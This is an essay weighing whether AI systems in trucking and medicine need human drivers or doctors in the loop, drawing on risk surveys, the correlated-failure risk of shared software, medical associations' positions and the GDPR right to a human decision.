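Surveys suggest that people want self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver seems less safe than their own driving to someone who believes they are 30% safer than average.

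That is a reason not to buy the car, but it doesn't apply to a truck that someone else would be driving. Answers to hypothetical questions may also change once people get used to the vehicles. Regulators should treat these surveys as a warning about backlash, but they need not adopt the numbers as a safety standard.

The gains from automation may also be smaller than the model implies, because human drivers are getting better equipment. *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023) estimated that features such as automatic emergency braking could prevent about 22% of the American road deaths otherwise expected by 2050, with a person still driving. If human drivers became 22% safer, a system that was 10% safer than the old drivers would be about 15% more dangerous than the new ones. The fair comparison for a driverless truck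 is therefore a new truck with a driver and automatic emergency braking.

### Ten percent fewer deaths, but different people

Suppose human truckers in some region kill 100 people a year, and self-driving trucks would kill 90 different people. Switching to self-driving trucks would save those 100 people but kill 90 who would otherwise have lived.

If nobody can tell in advance who the 90 will be, the case for the machine is good. Everyone's risk falls by 10%, so everyone has a reason to agree to the change beforehand. The families of the 90 may say that an attentive human would never have made that mistake, and they may be right. The 100 people tired truckers would have killed have an equally strong claim, but they will never know who they are, so nobody speaks for them.

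The case is much weaker if the danger shifts to a recognizable group. If deaths among road workers rose from 2 to 20 while deaths among everyone else fell from 98 to 70, the total would still fall from 100 to 90, but road workers would face ten times the risk so that others could be safer. They would have good reason to refuse, and Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that this kind of shift could happen.

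Removing the driver shifts the risk of dying in a truck crash entirely onto people outside the truck. In 2021, about 17% of the people who died in American crashes involving large trucks were inside the truck, according to NHTSA. If the region's 100 deaths follow that pattern, 17 are inside trucks and 83 are outside. Driverless trucks that killed 90 people would cut total deaths by 10%, but they would kill 8% more people outside the truck than human drivers did. A regulator that looked only at the total would approve trucks that were more dangerous to other road users. Regulators should count deaths outside the truck separately and require that number to fall too.

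### The argument for removing the person

The argument for removing the person depends on three premises: the system does less harm than the person would, adding a person would not reduce the harm further, and nobody has an overriding claim to a human decision. If all three are true, keeping a person wastes money and may cause deaths.

The most prominent medical version of this argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026 by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, and they think doctors who try to correct a superior AI will probably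 make care worse. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

Most of the evidence that AI does less harm comes from tests of separate tasks, often with simulated patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician who replied to the essay, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier. Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. That trial tested clinicians who used AI, so it is weak evidence about AI alone, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinic does. Still, the burden is on Emanuel and Khosla to show better outcomes, which would require trials of AI alone.

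Fewer errors also don't guarantee less harm. If doctors make 20 errors per 1,000 patients, one of them fatal, and software makes 10, two of them fatal, the software is more accurate but causes twice as many deaths.

The claim that a doctor adds nothing by rechecking every answer from a better machine is well supported. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also notes that AI alone can beat doctors who have the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, though it compares those tasks to licensing exams, which cover only part of a doctor's work. But Emanuel and Khosla go too far when they extend the claim to people "on the loop", such as a doctor who checks a sample of the machine's decisions the next day. That doctor leaves most decisions alone and can still discover that an update has gone wrong. Software that passes its doubtful cases to a doctor can also do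 better than software that decides everything, provided the doctor is better than the software at those cases.

### Where the medical associations stand

The two largest American physicians' organizations to take a position both want doctors to stay in charge, but they differ in how far evidence could change that. The American College of Physicians opposes letting Doctronic renew prescriptions by itself until independent evidence shows that this is safe, effective and fair. It sensibly asks for studies of whether the software misses important problems, since agreement with doctors can't establish that. But it also says that autonomous renewals must come with "appropriate physician oversight". If that means audits and a doctor on call, Utah's plan already includes much of it, but if a doctor must approve each renewal, no evidence could persuade the college to let the software renew prescriptions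 by itself.

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA. They also asked for a study of licensing and for laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Under the AMA's October framework, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

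The October and November positions are compatible, because a state can let software renew prescriptions without calling it a physician. But if evidence can justify giving AI authority, some level of evidence should be enough to let it act without a doctor's direction, and the June policy seems to rule that out.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that people with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't today, but many might change their minds if the model halved their chance of dying. Whyte also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. If it doesn't, the AMA has less reason to insist that a doctor control the test. Doctors, like truckers, have jobs to protect, so their associations' opposition is weak evidence of danger. But whatever their motive, the associations are right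 to demand studies of real outcomes.

### The argument for keeping a person

The strongest reason to keep people involved is that machines can all fail together. A good safety record may not reveal this danger, because the conditions that cause the failure may never have come up in testing. According to this argument, people can notice what the tests missed.

Suppose a drug maker issues a new warning, and each doctor has a 2% chance of misunderstanding it. Among 1,000 doctors who read it independently, about 20 will get it wrong, and there is almost no chance that as many as 50 will. If 1,000 clinics instead rely on the same software, which also has a 2% chance of misreading the warning, the expected number of clinics that get it wrong is still 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If the software is wrong, a patient who goes to another of these clinics for a second opinion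 will get the same mistake.

Failures like this have already happened. The San Francisco blackout stranded Waymo's cars all over the city because they all followed the same rule about dark traffic lights. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to cancel appointments and operations.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every copy, whereas truckers can't all be retrained overnight. Many doctors can also make the same mistake. In the 1980s, many gave flecainide and similar drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, confident that this would save lives. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991), Debra Echt and colleagues reported that 8.3% of the patients who took the drugs died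 within about ten months, compared with 3.5% of those who took a placebo.

That history is a reason to doubt that people will notice rare failures. Thousands of doctors had patients on these drugs, but it took a randomized trial to show that the drugs were killing patients. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 0.7 deaths without the drugs and 1.7 with them. No doctor can see a difference that small in their own practice, especially when heart attack patients often die anyway.

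Doctors have sometimes noticed harms that testing missed. In 1961, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany separately linked thalidomide, a sedative, to severe birth defects. But those defects were so unusual that a few cases were enough to raise suspicion. People are much better at spotting strange failures like these than ones that look like ordinary bad luck.

The person also has to be somewhere they can catch the system's faults. Someone in the cab of a truck usually can't react fast enough, and a doctor who approves individual prescriptions sees too few of them to find a pattern. In a service that treats 10,000 patients a day, a fault that harms 1 in 2,000 harms five people every day. A doctor who checks 100 cases a day will see one harmed patient about every 20 days and may well think it was a fluke. An analyst who follows up all the patients could find about 150 who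 were harmed in a month. McBride had prescribed thalidomide to pregnant patients, but noticed the danger only after delivering their babies.

Correlated failure is therefore a good reason to employ people who track outcomes and have the power to stop the whole system, and to keep enough drivers or doctors to take over when it is stopped. It gives little reason to have someone approve every decision. It also supports using software from more than one developer, so that a single fault can't stop every truck or mislead every clinic.

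### A right to a human decision

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were safer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions required by a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which usually require explicit consent.

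The Tech Policy Press article *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. A right to human review would be worth very little if the reviewer only glanced at the screen and confirmed the system's answer.

Aziz Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate in *A Right to a Human Decision*, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq would replace it with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could challenge in court if the system was inaccurate or discriminatory.

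Huq's criticism works well against the demand for an explanation. People often can't say accurately why they decided something, and a doctor who relies on a hunch may invent a reason afterwards. Software can also produce explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. The patient needs a reason they can check, such as the test result that ruled out an infection, and either a person or a machine could provide it.

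The wish to be heard is harder to dismiss. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process. If Medicare refuses a patient an injection, the patient may want to explain that the standard treatment has already failed. Software could record this and even change its answer. But if the software has misunderstood, a second request to it may fail for the same reason, so the patient needs a person who can overrule it. This justifies a right to appeal to a person, but not a requirement that a person make the first decision. Few patients would want to wait longer for an approval so that a person could give it.

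Dignity is the hardest ground to assess. A patient could feel insulted if a machine told them they were dying, even if every word was correct and kind. But a doctor who spends 72 seconds on a case and never looks up also shows the patient little respect. Dignity seems to require that someone take the patient seriously when the news is terrible or the choice is personal, and it seems to depend much less on who reads the X-ray.

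Many patients prefer a human doctor. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would do the assessment and 26% when a computer would, although the students had been told that both were equally accurate. The researchers found that people feared a machine would overlook what was unique about them. Both studies are older than today's medical AI. They support offering patients a choice, but some patients' preference for a human is no reason to deny the software to others.

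The choice between AI-only care and a doctor may not stay equally open to all patients. The physician Robert Wachter, whom Emanuel and Khosla quote, expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". If it is cheaper but worse, poor patients may have no real alternative, and a health service would need to guarantee them a doctor. If it is better, patients who pay extra for a doctor will get worse care.

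### Why the claim is weaker on a highway

Almost nobody demands that a human decide when a truck should brake. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A diagnosis is about a particular person, who has a history to tell and may have to live with the treatment. A person in a stopped car just needs the truck behind to brake, and that decision doesn't involve judging them as an individual.

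However, patients can usually refuse an automated diagnosis. Someone who distrusts Nolla's app can see a dermatologist, but a motorist on Interstate 45 can't choose what is driving the truck behind them. No one asked other road users whether they accepted driverless trucks or human truckers, including the truckers who drive tired, and no road could operate if every motorist had a veto. Legislators consent on the public's behalf, which is reasonable if the people exposed to the risk end up safer.

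Motorists don't choose to share the road with a driverless truck, which is a reason to hold trucks to a stricter safety standard than a medical service that people choose for themselves. An adult who understands that an acne app is slightly less accurate than a dermatologist may sensibly accept the difference for a price of $4.99. Motorists aren't compensated for sharing the road with a cheaper truck, so it should be at least as safe for them as one with a careful driver.
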